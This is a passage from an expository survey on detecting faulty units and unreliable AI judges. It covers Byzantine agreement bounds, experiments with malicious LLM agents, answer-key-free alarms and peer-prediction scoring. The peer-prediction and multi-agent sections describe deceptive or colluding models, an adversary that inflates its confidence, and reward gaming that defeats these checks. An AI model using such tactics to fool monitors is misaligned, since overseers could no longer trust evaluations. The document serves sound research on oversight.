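This system has 16 possible failures, three for each output and one for each module. With 1,650 snapshots and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.5 mistakes per snapshot. The guarantee holds for any number of faults, but it requires correct answers for the labelled snapshots and assumes that they are independent and typical of future driving. These snapshots were taken 0.3 seconds apart in ten staged scenes, so they are neither independent nor typical.

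Another scene, which was not in the monitor's training data, showed a deer crossing a straight road. The radar detected the deer but the camera didn't, so a check failed, and the probabilistic monitor correctly identified the camera as the faulty component. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten repetitions under different conditions, the warning time averaged 7.54 seconds, with no false alarms. The monitor only raised alarms and did not control the brakes.

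Between the first alarm and the collision, however, the monitor raised no alarm for a few metres. The deer had moved out of the radar's view and into the lidar's, and the lidar missed it as well. The camera and the lidar now both showed a clear road, so the checks passed.

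## Reaching a verdict without a trusted collector of results

The methods described so far rely on a collector that never fails. If the collector is a computer or an AI model, it can be faulty too, and none of the units tests it. Butler and Rosen (1988) point out in *Properties of c-Correctability in Self-Diagnosing Systems* that the reliability of the whole system then depends critically on the collector.

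Several collectors could vote, but something would still have to count the votes. Barborak, Malek and Dahbura (1993), in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, explain that this becomes a problem when several units must act on the same verdict. If only one user needs the verdict, it can count the votes itself, because a counting error is then just one more way for that user to fail. But if five AI agents have to decide together whose work to ignore, each of them must reach the same verdict.

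### Believing only the units one has tested

In *distributed diagnosis*, every unit acts as its own collector. In Kuhl and Reddy's early algorithm SELF, sound units send their test results to their neighbours, which pass them on until every unit can classify all the others. But faulty units can pass on false results, so in 1984 Hosseini, Kuhl and Reddy addressed this problem with an algorithm called NEW_SELF. As Thulasiraman and Su describe it, a unit accepts reports from a neighbour only if its own test has found that neighbour sound.

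In the earlier circle of five units, each unit tests the next two. If only B is faulty, A's tests show that B is faulty and C is sound, so A ignores B's reports and accepts C's reports that D and E are sound. C accepts reports from D and E in the same way and passes them on to A. B can report anything about C and D, but only A and E test B, and both find it faulty, so neither accepts its reports. Every report that A accepts therefore comes from a sound unit and has passed only through sound units.

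The algorithm works if every sound unit's results reach every other sound unit. Thulasiraman and Su write that t + 1 testers per unit are enough for this, one more than the minimum needed with a trusted collector. If a unit had only t testers, they could all be faulty, and no sound unit would accept its reports.

Even with enough testers for each unit, though, reports may not reach every unit. For example, if six units form two separate groups of three and each unit tests the other two in its group, every unit has the two testers needed for one fault, but no report passes between the groups. The circle avoids this problem if each unit tests the next t + 1. At most t faulty units can lie between one sound unit and the next, so each sound unit tests the next sound one, and reports can travel all the way round.

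A sound unit that does its own diagnosis doesn't need to be in the majority. In the earlier example, A, B and C were faulty and approved one another, and a collector wrongly cleared them. But D and E have each tested all three and found them faulty. Neither has to prove that it is sound. D's verdict is right if D is sound, and a faulty D's conclusions would be unreliable in any case.

An outsider who asked all five units would still get two different verdicts, and three of the units would give the wrong one. Butler and Rosen describe a scheme by Meyer and Masson in which the most common verdict is the right one, but only if the number of faults is limited. So an outsider who has to act on the verdicts again needs a limit on the number of faults.

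The system also needs a way to switch off faulty units. Butler and Rosen propose a circuit simple enough to make extremely reliable at low cost. It disables a unit whenever at least d enabled units report it as faulty, and otherwise enables it. If each of n units tests every other, this rule removes up to c faulty units and no sound ones if and only if c < d ≤ n − c. With five units and two faults, d must be 3, the same threshold a collector could use when counting fault reports.

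With fewer tests, the circuit can fail where a collector would succeed. Butler and Rosen give a system of six units in which a collector can always identify two faulty ones, but no value of d works. For example, if d is 1, two faulty units that report every unit they test as faulty can disable all four sound units, leaving no enabled unit to report the faulty ones.

Later algorithms need much less testing. In 1992, Bianchini and Buskens combined distributed diagnosis with adaptive testing, and engineers used their algorithm to monitor a large production network. According to Duarte and colleagues, for n units it needs at most n tests per round, but news of a fault can take n rounds to reach every unit. A hierarchical version from 1998 shortens this to at most (log₂ n)² rounds, which for 1,024 units means 100 rounds instead of 1,024.

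### Three units and one liar

Distributed diagnosis works because sound units detect faulty ones by testing them. But units often have to act on information they can't test, such as a reading from a single sensor. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) analyses this situation as a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Without a single collector, a faulty unit can send conflicting information to different units, even without malice. For example, a faulty device may put out a borderline signal on a shared wire that some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

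One unit, the sender, has a value to give to the others. A solution to the problem, known as *Byzantine agreement*, must meet two conditions:

- All sound receivers use the same value.
- If the sender is sound, they use the value it sent.

Suppose unit A has checked a program and must send the result, pass or fail, to units B and C. At most one of the three units is faulty, and B and C can each report to the other what it received from A. The table shows two possible situations.

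| Faulty unit | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B that A said |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail |

B receives the same two messages in both situations, so it can't distinguish the situations. It must use "pass" in the first, where A is sound, and therefore in the second as well. By the same reasoning, C must use "fail" whenever A sends it "fail", regardless of B's message. In the second situation, B and C are both sound but use different values, which breaks the first condition.

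Exchanging more messages doesn't help B and C. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three units can't solve the problem even with unlimited rounds of messages. Accepting approximate agreement doesn't help either. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit applies to generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

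### Four units and the 3f + 1 bound

With a fourth unit, D, one round of relaying is enough. A sends its verdict to B, C and D, and each of them relays what it received to the other two. Each receiver then has three versions of the verdict and uses the majority.

If D is faulty and A sent "pass", B has "pass" from A, "pass" from C and an unreliable value from D. It uses "pass", and so does C. If A is faulty, it might send "pass" to B and C and "fail" to D. B, C and D relay these values correctly, so each has two passes and one fail, and all three use "pass". Whatever A sends, the three sound receivers end up with the same three values and so use the same result, though that result may be wrong because A is faulty.

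In general, agreement with f faulty units requires at least 3f + 1 units. Suppose a procedure let 3f units agree despite f faulty ones. Three units could then each simulate f of them. If one of the three were faulty, at most f of the simulated units would be faulty, so the procedure would still work and the other two would agree. But three units can't guarantee agreement when one is faulty, so no such procedure exists.

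Pease and colleagues also showed that 3f + 1 units are enough, with f + 1 rounds of messages, but the number of messages grows quickly. Four units with one fault need nine messages for each value sent. With Lamport and colleagues' procedure, seven units with two faults need 156, and ten units with three faults need 3,609.

### Signed messages

The three-unit case fails because C can misquote A without B detecting it. Three units are enough to handle one fault if A signs its messages and no other unit can forge its signature. If C is faulty, it can't produce a "fail" signed by A, so B uses the "pass" it received from A. If A is faulty and signs both a "pass" and a "fail", B and C show each other the messages they received. The signatures prove that A sent conflicting results, so B and C both use a default agreed in advance, such as "fail".

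With more faults, each receiver adds its own signature to a message before passing it on. Lamport and colleagues prove that this works for any number of faulty units. Yet in a later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, Lamport says that 2f + 1 units are required with signatures. The two results probably refer to different tasks. Signatures let the sound units agree on what each unit sent, however many units are faulty. But if they then take a majority vote on those values, the sound units are sure to win only if they outnumber the faulty ones.

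Lamport adds in his note that if nobody is attacking the system, the signatures need only withstand random faults, so they require much less computation than real digital signatures. Most engineers missed this point and used systems with 3f + 1 processors where 2f + 1 would have been enough, and some missed the problem entirely. A former Boeing employee told Lamport that the company's passenger-aircraft designers had known about the problem since 1986, but those working on its military aircraft in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not understand it.

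Signatures help less when nobody knows how long a message may take. A unit then can't tell a silent faulty unit from a slow sound one, so it must be able to decide after hearing from only n − f units. If n is 3f, two sound units might hear from sets of 2f units that share only f members, and those f could all be faulty and tell each of the two something different. With 3f + 1 units, any two sets of 2f + 1 share at least f + 1 members, at least one of which is sound. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, notes that when message delays have no known bound, the limit of one third holds even if the units have trusted signing keys.

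### Why diagnosis needs fewer units

The table compares these requirements with the 2t + 1 units that diagnosis needs. In every case, f is the number of faulty units.

| Task | Units needed | Most faults among seven units |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted collector identifies the faulty units from mutual tests | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Units agree on a value by unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 2 |
| Units agree by majority vote, with signed messages and a known limit on delays | 2f + 1 | 3 |
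| Units agree by signed messages, with no known limit on delays | 3f + 1 | 2 |

The first two rows describe different problems. Diagnosis means finding out which units are faulty, and it assumes that all the test results reach one reader unaltered. Agreement requires only that the sound units use the same value, and Pease and colleagues note that their procedure need not reveal which units are faulty. Barborak and colleagues describe agreement as masking faults and diagnosis as identifying them. A system that has identified its faulty units can give each remaining unit a different job, whereas masking by majority vote requires several units to do the same job.

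Diagnosis can work with fewer units because its tests provide evidence that messages alone don't. Suppose B and C in the three-unit case could each test A, and sound testers were never wrong. If A were faulty, both would discover this and use the default. If A were sound, both would use what it had told them directly. Three units would then be enough, even without signatures. AI reviewers can't test one another with such certainty, so it isn't safe to assume that the smaller number is enough for them.

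### Groups of AI agents that have to agree

The theory also assumes that sound units follow the procedure exactly, but language-model agents often have no fixed procedure. They read one another's messages and decide what to propose next.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents to settle on a whole number from 0 to 50 within 50 rounds. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another, and they ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended with all agents agreeing on one of their starting numbers. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent. Just telling the larger model's agents that malicious agents might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

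Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four malicious agents in a group with eight sound ones, all running on the larger model. The 3f + 1 bound allows for up to three malicious agents, since four would require 13 agents and the group had only 12. Yet even one malicious agent made the success rate collapse. The group usually ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to 15 sound agents and a varying number of malicious ones, using an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With 15 sound agents, the bound allows up to seven malicious ones. They also tried a classical remedy, a filter that removes the few highest and few lowest numbers each sound agent receives before that agent makes its next proposal. The table gives the share of runs that ended in agreement when the filter removed six numbers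 from each end. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

| Malicious agents | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The unaided agents failed well within the bound in both experiments. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the bound guarantees only that a successful procedure exists, and these agents weren't following one. More time didn't help. With six malicious agents and no filter, Anand and Pappas saw no agreement in any run, whether the agents had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

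In both experiments, each malicious agent had to send the same number to everybody, so neither tested the difficulty behind the bound. All the agents saw the same proposals, and a fixed rule such as "take the median" would have brought the sound agents to the same number in one round. A team that needs its agents to agree on a number should probably use ordinary code to choose it from their proposals.

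The filter also kept working with more than seven malicious agents. Anand and Pappas explain that exceeding the bound only means that some adversary could succeed, and theirs was weak. Its agents pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes numbers. Malicious agents that proposed numbers within the sound agents' range might evade it. The theory matched the results more closely in a network where some pairs of agents couldn't communicate. It guarantees that a filtering procedure works there with up to four malicious agents. Even the unaided agents usually reached agreement when there were four or fewer, and did worse when there were more.

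Real agents may well be able to send different messages to different colleagues. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) handles this with *reliable broadcast*, a messaging procedure that keeps sound agents from accepting conflicting messages from the same sender. It assumes at least 3f + 1 agents.

Some group tasks are impossible with even one faulty member, however large the group is. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four agents play a game in which each chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. An agent that chooses the hare always earns 3 points. One that chooses the stag earns 10 points if all four do, and nothing otherwise. Without a faulty agent, all four chose the stag in 77 per cent of rounds. With one agent that always announced "stag" and then chose the hare, the figure was necessarily zero. The result therefore doesn't test the bound for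 Byzantine agreement, under which four units are enough to tolerate one fault.

The other three agents all saw the deception after the first round and would have earned more by switching to the hare, but 43 per cent of their second-round choices were still for the stag. Their choices differed mostly by model. Agents running on Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched for good, while those running on Qwen and Llama kept trying to cooperate. Sound agents with the same information can therefore act differently, which the classical procedures don't allow for.

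### When agents can check the answer themselves

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of language-model agents often tolerate more faulty members than the classical limit of one third. They tested groups of seven agents, up to six of them "malicious", on ten mathematics questions and ten questions about whether a request was safe to answer. When six agents were malicious and all seven could communicate with one another, the share of agents with the right answer to the mathematics questions rose from 63 to 81 per cent after discussion.

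But the malicious agents in this test were just a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, working alongside GPT-4o-mini. If six of the seven agents had always been wrong, at most 14 per cent of the first answers could have been right. More were, so the weaker agents must often have been right from the start. The task also differs from Byzantine agreement, where a receiver cannot work out what the sender should have said. An agent can solve a mathematics question itself and reject a wrong answer, even if most of the group supports it.

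Zheng and colleagues then weighted each agent's answer by its confidence. In one version, a small classifier estimated this confidence from the model's internal activity. The one sound agent outweighed the six that were wrong, and all seven ended with the right answer to every question. But the classifier had been trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so the group no longer relied only on its members' reports.

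In another version, the agents state their own confidence, which a malicious agent can exaggerate. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested confidence weighting with four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that always claimed complete confidence. They compared it with their own method, in which each agent scores the answers it receives and discards up to three that score lower than its own. The table shows how often the strong agents were right before and after the discussion, when all seven agents could communicate directly.

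| Task | Confidence stated by the sender | Scores given by the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |

The 3f + 1 bound doesn't clearly predict either result. Seven agents are enough to tolerate one faulty member, but the group would need ten if the two weak agents also count as faulty. The results depended more on whose judgement the agents relied on. When they trusted the sender's stated confidence, the adversary's wrong answers spread to agents that had been right.

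Scoring by the receiving agent resembles the rule in NEW_SELF, where a unit believes only the units it has tested itself. This scoring protected the strong agents but didn't make them more accurate. It lacks the guarantee that NEW_SELF gets from perfect tests, because the score is only that agent's opinion. An agent that can't recognise a wrong answer may score it highly and keep it.

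## What agreement and disagreement reveal about AI judges

The methods described so far sort units into sound and faulty. Even good AI judges make some mistakes, so it is more useful to know how often each one is right, but this can't be measured directly if the correct answers are unknown.

A single percentage can also mislead. If 90 of 100 programs are good, a judge that passes everything is right 90 per cent of the time but never catches a bad program. It is safer to measure separately the share of good programs that the judge passes and the share of bad ones that it rejects.

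### What disagreement proves

Suppose two judges each pass or reject the same 100 programs, and their verdicts differ on 30. On each of those 30 programs, exactly one judge is wrong, so together they have made at least 30 errors. One of them must have made at least 15, so they can't both be more than 85 per cent accurate.

The other 70 programs are less informative because the judges are either both right or both wrong on each one, and the verdicts don't show which. If the judges agreed on all 100 programs, they would have the same score, but it could be anything from 0 to 100. Disagreement, by contrast, proves that at least one judge made a mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds an evaluation method on this asymmetry in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*.

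Statistics that measure how divided a panel is have the same limitation. One of them, vote entropy, is highest when the votes split evenly and zero when they are unanimous. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a unanimously wrong panel therefore scores zero, the same as a unanimously right one.

### Ruling out scores by counting

Corrada-Emmanuel's method starts with every score that a judge could have and removes those that its answers make impossible. The basic example is a test of ten questions with two possible answers each. Suppose a judge must pass or reject ten programs. Three unknown numbers describe how well it did: how many programs are good, how many of the good ones it passed, and how many of the bad ones it rejected.

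- **Before the judge answers**, there are 286 possible combinations. If three programs are good, for instance, the judge can pass from zero to three of them and reject from zero to seven of the bad ones, which gives 4 × 8 = 32 combinations. The total for all possible numbers of good programs is 286.
- **The judge passes four programs and rejects six.** It can't have more than four correct passes or six correct rejections, which leaves 210 combinations.
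- **The numbers must also add up.** Every good program is either a correct pass or a wrong rejection. Once we choose the number of correct passes (zero to four) and correct rejections (zero to six), the number of good programs follows. That leaves 5 × 7 = 35 combinations.

Elsewhere the paper gives the first two totals as 285 and 235, but these are slips.

For example, the last step rules out the combination of seven good programs, three correct passes and one correct rejection. If only one of the judge's six rejections was correct, the other five rejected programs were good. That leaves only two good programs among those the judge passed, so it can't have passed three good ones.

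The 35 remaining combinations still include every overall score from zero to ten. A judge's own totals can never show that it is unreliable, because its answers might all be correct. Comparing two judges is more informative, because the same answer key must apply to both.

### An alarm that needs no answer key

Suppose one judge passes nine of the ten programs and another passes only one. The user requires each judge to be right about more than half of the good programs and more than half of the bad ones.

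The strict judge passed only one program, so it meets the requirement only if at most one program is good. The lenient judge rejected only one, so it meets the requirement only if at most one is bad. With ten programs, both conditions can't hold, so at least one judge fails the requirement. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this kind of proof a *no-knowledge alarm*.

Such an alarm can't show which judge failed. Here, the strict judge failed if nine programs are good, the lenient one failed if nine are bad, and both failed if there are five of each. The requirement also has to cover every label. If it covered only good programs, the alarm couldn't fire, because there might be just one good program, which both judges passed.

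The same reasoning gives a quick check for any number of judges and labels. A judge can't be right about a label more often than it used that label. So if every judge is to be right more than half the time on a label, the number of times that label appears in the answer key must be less than double the lowest number of times any judge gave it. If the largest counts this allows for each label add up to less than the number of questions, no answer key works and the alarm fires. In the example, the key could contain at most one good program and one bad one, but there are ten programs.

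Comparing only totals can miss an obvious conflict. Suppose two judges compare 20 pairs of essays, and each prefers the left-hand essay ten times and declares ten ties. Their totals are identical, so they don't trigger the alarm. But if one judge declares a tie whenever the other prefers the left-hand essay, at most one of them can be right about each pair, so they can't both be right more than half the time. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore extends the method to question-by-question results so that it can detect such cases.

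These alarms require no limit on the number of faulty judges and no assumption that judges make mistakes independently. A false alarm is impossible if the questions have correct answers and the counting is right.

### The published example should not set off the alarm

Corrada-Emmanuel's main example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people and AI judges compare chatbots' answers. Two graders, GPT-4 and a vote among the benchmark's authors, label each pair of answers as a win for model A, a win for model B or a tie. One grader gave the three labels 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. Both 2025 papers conclude from these totals that the graders can't both be more than 50 per cent accurate on every label. One of them adds that the alarm would fire at any threshold above 46 per cent.

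These claims are wrong. Suppose the correct answer is model A in five cases, model B in 15 and a tie in five. The next two tables are confusion matrices, which compare each grader's grades with this answer key.

Grader with totals of 5, 10 and 10:

| Correct grade | Graded A | Graded B | Graded tie | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 pairs) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| B (15 pairs) | 1 | 8 | 6 | 53% |
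| Tie (5 pairs) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 60% |

Grader with totals of 4, 18 and 3:

| Correct grade | Graded A | Graded B | Graded tie | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 pairs) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| B (15 pairs) | 0 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| Tie (5 pairs) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 60% |

The columns add up to the observed totals, and both graders are above 50 per cent on every label, so the alarm should not fire. The quick check gives the same result, because the key may contain up to 7 As, 19 Bs and 5 ties, which add up to 31, more than the 25 needed. Of the 351 possible sets of totals for the key, 25 allow both graders to exceed 50 per cent on all three labels. The alarm would fire only if the user required an accuracy above some threshold of two-thirds or more.

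The question-by-question results don't support the alarm either. If the grader that chose A four times, B 18 times and a tie three times were right on every question, the other would be right on three of the four As, ten of the 18 Bs and all three ties.

The two papers also swap the graders' names. The tables in the paper on no-knowledge alarms attribute the totals of 5, 10 and 10 to GPT-4, while the other paper attributes them to the benchmark's authors. That paper's list of individual grades supports the attribution to the authors. In the same list, GPT-4's totals are 5, 18 and 2 instead of 4, 18 and 3, but these wouldn't set off a 50 per cent alarm either.

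Both graders fall short when compared with a key based on human experts' votes. The authors' vote was right on one of the four As, and GPT-4 was right on one of the seven ties. But the totals aren't enough to prove that the graders fall short. Judges can be much worse than the user requires without setting off the alarm.

The answer key may also be wrong. Human experts agreed on only about 80 per cent of MT-Bench comparisons. When two experts disagree, at most one is right, so two experts who agree at that rate can't both be more than 90 per cent accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that researchers who build answer keys from experts' votes should report this kind of limit. Researchers can also run the check with a proposed key included as another judge. If adding the key sets off the alarm, the judges or the key may be at fault.

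If the alarm does not go off, the user learns very little. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) states that this logic can never prove that all the classifiers are working correctly.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Statistical methods can go further and estimate how accurate each judge is, but they need an assumption about how judges make mistakes. The best-known method comes from medicine, where clinicians may record different findings for the same patient and the truth may never be known. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from the findings alone. The procedure alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the judges' accuracy:

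1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a provisional key.
2. Score each judge against the key.
3. Use the scores to work out how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to the better judges.
4. Score the judges again using these probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the scores stop changing.

The full method also estimates how common each answer is and how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. A simpler example has three judges, A, B and C, and 100 programs to pass or reject. Half of the programs are good, and each judge is as accurate on good programs as on bad ones. The judges' true accuracy is 90 per cent for A, 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C. If their errors are independent, the expected results are as follows.

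| Verdicts | Questions |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 51 |
| C differs from A and B | 23 |
| B differs from A and C | 15 |
| A differs from B and C | 11 |

A is in the majority on 89 questions, B on 85 and C on 77, and these counts are their first scores. The scores are too high for B and C, which get credit whenever they outvote A, even if A is right.

The next step treats these scores as accuracies. If A disagrees with B and C, either A is wrong and the others are right, with a relative weight of 0.11 × 0.85 × 0.77 = 0.072, or the reverse, with a weight of 0.89 × 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.031. The majority therefore has about a 70 per cent chance of being right. The same calculation gives 83 per cent when B is outvoted, 93 per cent when C is, and over 99 per cent when all three agree. A now gets 30 per cent credit for each of the 11 questions on which it was outvoted, and less than full credit for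 the others. The new scores are 88, 82 and 72.

After more rounds, the scores settle at the true values of 90, 80 and 70. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". When B and C outvote A, their answer now has only a 51 per cent chance of being right. A simple majority vote would treat those 11 answers as being as certain as the rest.

It may seem surprising that agreement can reveal accuracy at all. It can do so because two accurate judges with independent errors agree more often than two poor ones. If A and B have accuracies a and b, the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is

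(2a − 1)(2b − 1)

A and B agree on 74 questions and disagree on 26, a difference of 0.48. For A and C the difference is 0.32, and for B and C it is 0.24. Multiplying the two differences that involve A and dividing by the third leaves only A's accuracy:

(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and A's accuracy is either 90 or 10 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, B's is 20 and C's is 30. This second solution reverses every estimated answer and fits the results equally well. The procedure picks the first solution only because it starts by treating the majority answer as correct. That choice needs outside support, as the limit t does in diagnosis, and a few known answers could provide it.

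The independence assumption matters just as much. Suppose C copies B, so that both are 80 per cent accurate and always agree. The same formula would then rate B and C as perfect and A, the best judge, as 74 per cent accurate. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, write that AI judges are often not independent because they share training data, designs, prompts and ways of failing.

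### An estimate that exposes its own error

Sometimes a failed assumption produces an impossible result. *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, part of the guide to NTQR, a software package for evaluating judges without an answer key, gives an example. Gemini Pro, a Mistral model and GPT-4-Turbo checked 281 pieces of step-by-step arithmetic by another model, PaLM 2, of which 237 contained mistakes.

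Gemini Pro and the Mistral model missed nearly all the mistakes, so they usually outvoted GPT-4-Turbo when it found one. The majority verdict was right on only 83 pieces of arithmetic, while GPT-4-Turbo alone was right on 232. The table gives each judge's accuracy on flawed arithmetic, then on sound arithmetic.

| Judge | Actual accuracy | Using the majority as the key | Assuming independent errors |
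|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 9% / 86% | 47% / 97% | 8% / 85% |
| Mistral | 11% / 98% | 58% / 100% | 13% / 104% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89% / 48% | 100% / 20% | 93% / 50% |

Using the majority vote as the answer key makes the Mistral model look acceptable on both labels, although it missed 89 per cent of the flawed arithmetic. The estimates that assume independence are much closer to the truth, but one of them is an impossible 104 per cent, so the assumption can't be exactly true for this test. The majority method never produces impossible estimates, so its errors can't be detected this way.

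This example makes estimation look easier than it is. The judges' errors happened to be almost independent. The calculation also produced two mirror-image solutions, and the guide used the known answers to choose between them.

An estimate can also seem plausible but be badly wrong. In a test described in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023), the method estimated that one label made up 21 per cent of the answers when the true figure was 40 per cent.

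### Learning how much weight each judge deserves

Many AI judges compare two pieces of text instead of marking each one right or wrong. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, adapt a standard method for turning such comparisons into a ranking, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each text a quality score, s, and assumes that the bigger the difference between two scores, the more likely a judge is to prefer the better text. Their version, BT-σ, adds a number σ for each judge. The probability that judge k prefers text i to text j is

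1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ))

As a judge's σ grows, it distinguishes less sharply between good and bad texts, and its choices come closer to guessing. If one text scores 2 points more than another, a judge with σ = 1 has an 88 per cent chance of preferring the higher-scoring text, while a judge with σ = 4 has only a 62 per cent chance. An algorithm finds the text scores and σ values that best fit all the comparisons, without using any human ratings.

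Qian and colleagues tested this with eight small open models as judges. They used two datasets, SummEval, which has 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, and Topical-Chat, which has six possible replies to each of 60 conversations. Each judge compared every pair of texts in both orders, because AI judges can favour whichever text comes first. The table gives the average correlation between the resulting rankings and human ones, where 1 means identical order.

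| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average the judges' probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry, with equal weight for every judge | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| Bradley–Terry, with judges adjusted using human ratings | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.598 |

BT-σ did slightly better than a method that had access to human ratings. But most of the improvement over simple averaging came from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and learning how much to trust each judge added only about 0.01. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 on SummEval with the ordinary model, so the other seven judges added almost nothing. Still, BT-σ users don't have to know in advance which judge is best.

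The σ values measure consistency more directly than correctness. A judge is inconsistent if it prefers text 1 to text 2, text 2 to text 3, and text 3 to text 1. On SummEval, judges' learned reliability, 1/σ, had a correlation of 0.90 with how well they avoided such loops and 0.72 with how well they matched human rankings.

A judge that always prefers the longer text is perfectly consistent, so it could get a high weight even if its judgements are poor. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share such a bias, the method can't distinguish them from a correct majority. The method also needs the probabilities behind each judge's choice, which closed models often don't provide.

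### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

The discussion so far has assumed that the judges' behaviour is fixed. If their scores affect their training, they may learn to raise the scores without becoming more accurate. A reward for agreement is especially easy to exploit. In *Cohort Organized Learning*, O'Shea and Monzani (2026) trained five small neural networks to sort 64 data points into three groups by agreeing with one another. Without a safeguard, the networks put every point in the same group.

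Economists developed *peer prediction* for situations where nobody can check the answers. It rewards an answer for the information it gives about other people's answers. If everybody always gives the same answer, that answer earns no reward because it was already predictable. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a related measure to assess how well AI models review research papers, a task with no single correct answer.

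Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to the training and evaluation of language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is

log P(target answer, given the source answer) − log P(target answer)

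The source answer is scored, and the expert tries to predict the target answer. For example, if reading the source answer raises the probability of the target answer from 20 to 50 per cent, the score is 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10 per cent, the score is −0.69. Each model takes both roles with every other model, and its final score is an average.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models and experts have the same background beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by being the only one to deceive. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward. They also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided there are enough models and experts. Neither result covers models that collude.

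In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter AI judge choose the preferred answers worked less well.

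Peer prediction also detected deception better as the size gap between the expert and the other models grew. It worked well when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert, while ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can work out the answer with little help from the source, while a weak expert depends on the source much more, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one does more damage.

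The method works less well with capable experts and in some subjects. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter AI judge reached 0.24. Such correlations are usually low because an answer is either right or wrong, while scores vary continuously. Averages over whole subjects are more informative. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

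Collusion remains a problem for peer prediction. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of the same model, with a 7-billion-parameter expert. A single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher in most of these comparisons, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. So peer prediction can reward honesty without an honest majority, but it isn't guaranteed to.

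Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler question that works with any language model. They ask an AI judge whether two responses come from the same source, such as the same document, instead of which response is better. The score is the share of matching pairs that the judge recognises, plus the share of mismatched pairs that it recognises, minus 1. A judge that recognises 80 per cent of matching pairs and 70 per cent of mismatched ones gives a score of 0.5, while guessing gives 0.

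Robertson and Koyejo then altered responses in ways designed to fool a judge. They measured how often a method scored a pair of faithful responses higher than a pair with one problematic response. Their method did so 70 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 54 to 67 per cent for asking about quality and an expected 50 per cent for guessing. A model that only rewords its own response can't add information about the source, so it can't raise the true amount of shared information. But models can still cheat by adding material that matches without being useful.

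Even these methods compare different models' answers, while Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, proposes comparing repeated runs of one model. The model answers a question twice. If the answers differ, it scores −1. If they match, it answers new, randomly chosen questions until it repeats that answer, and its score is the number of new questions it needed, minus 1.

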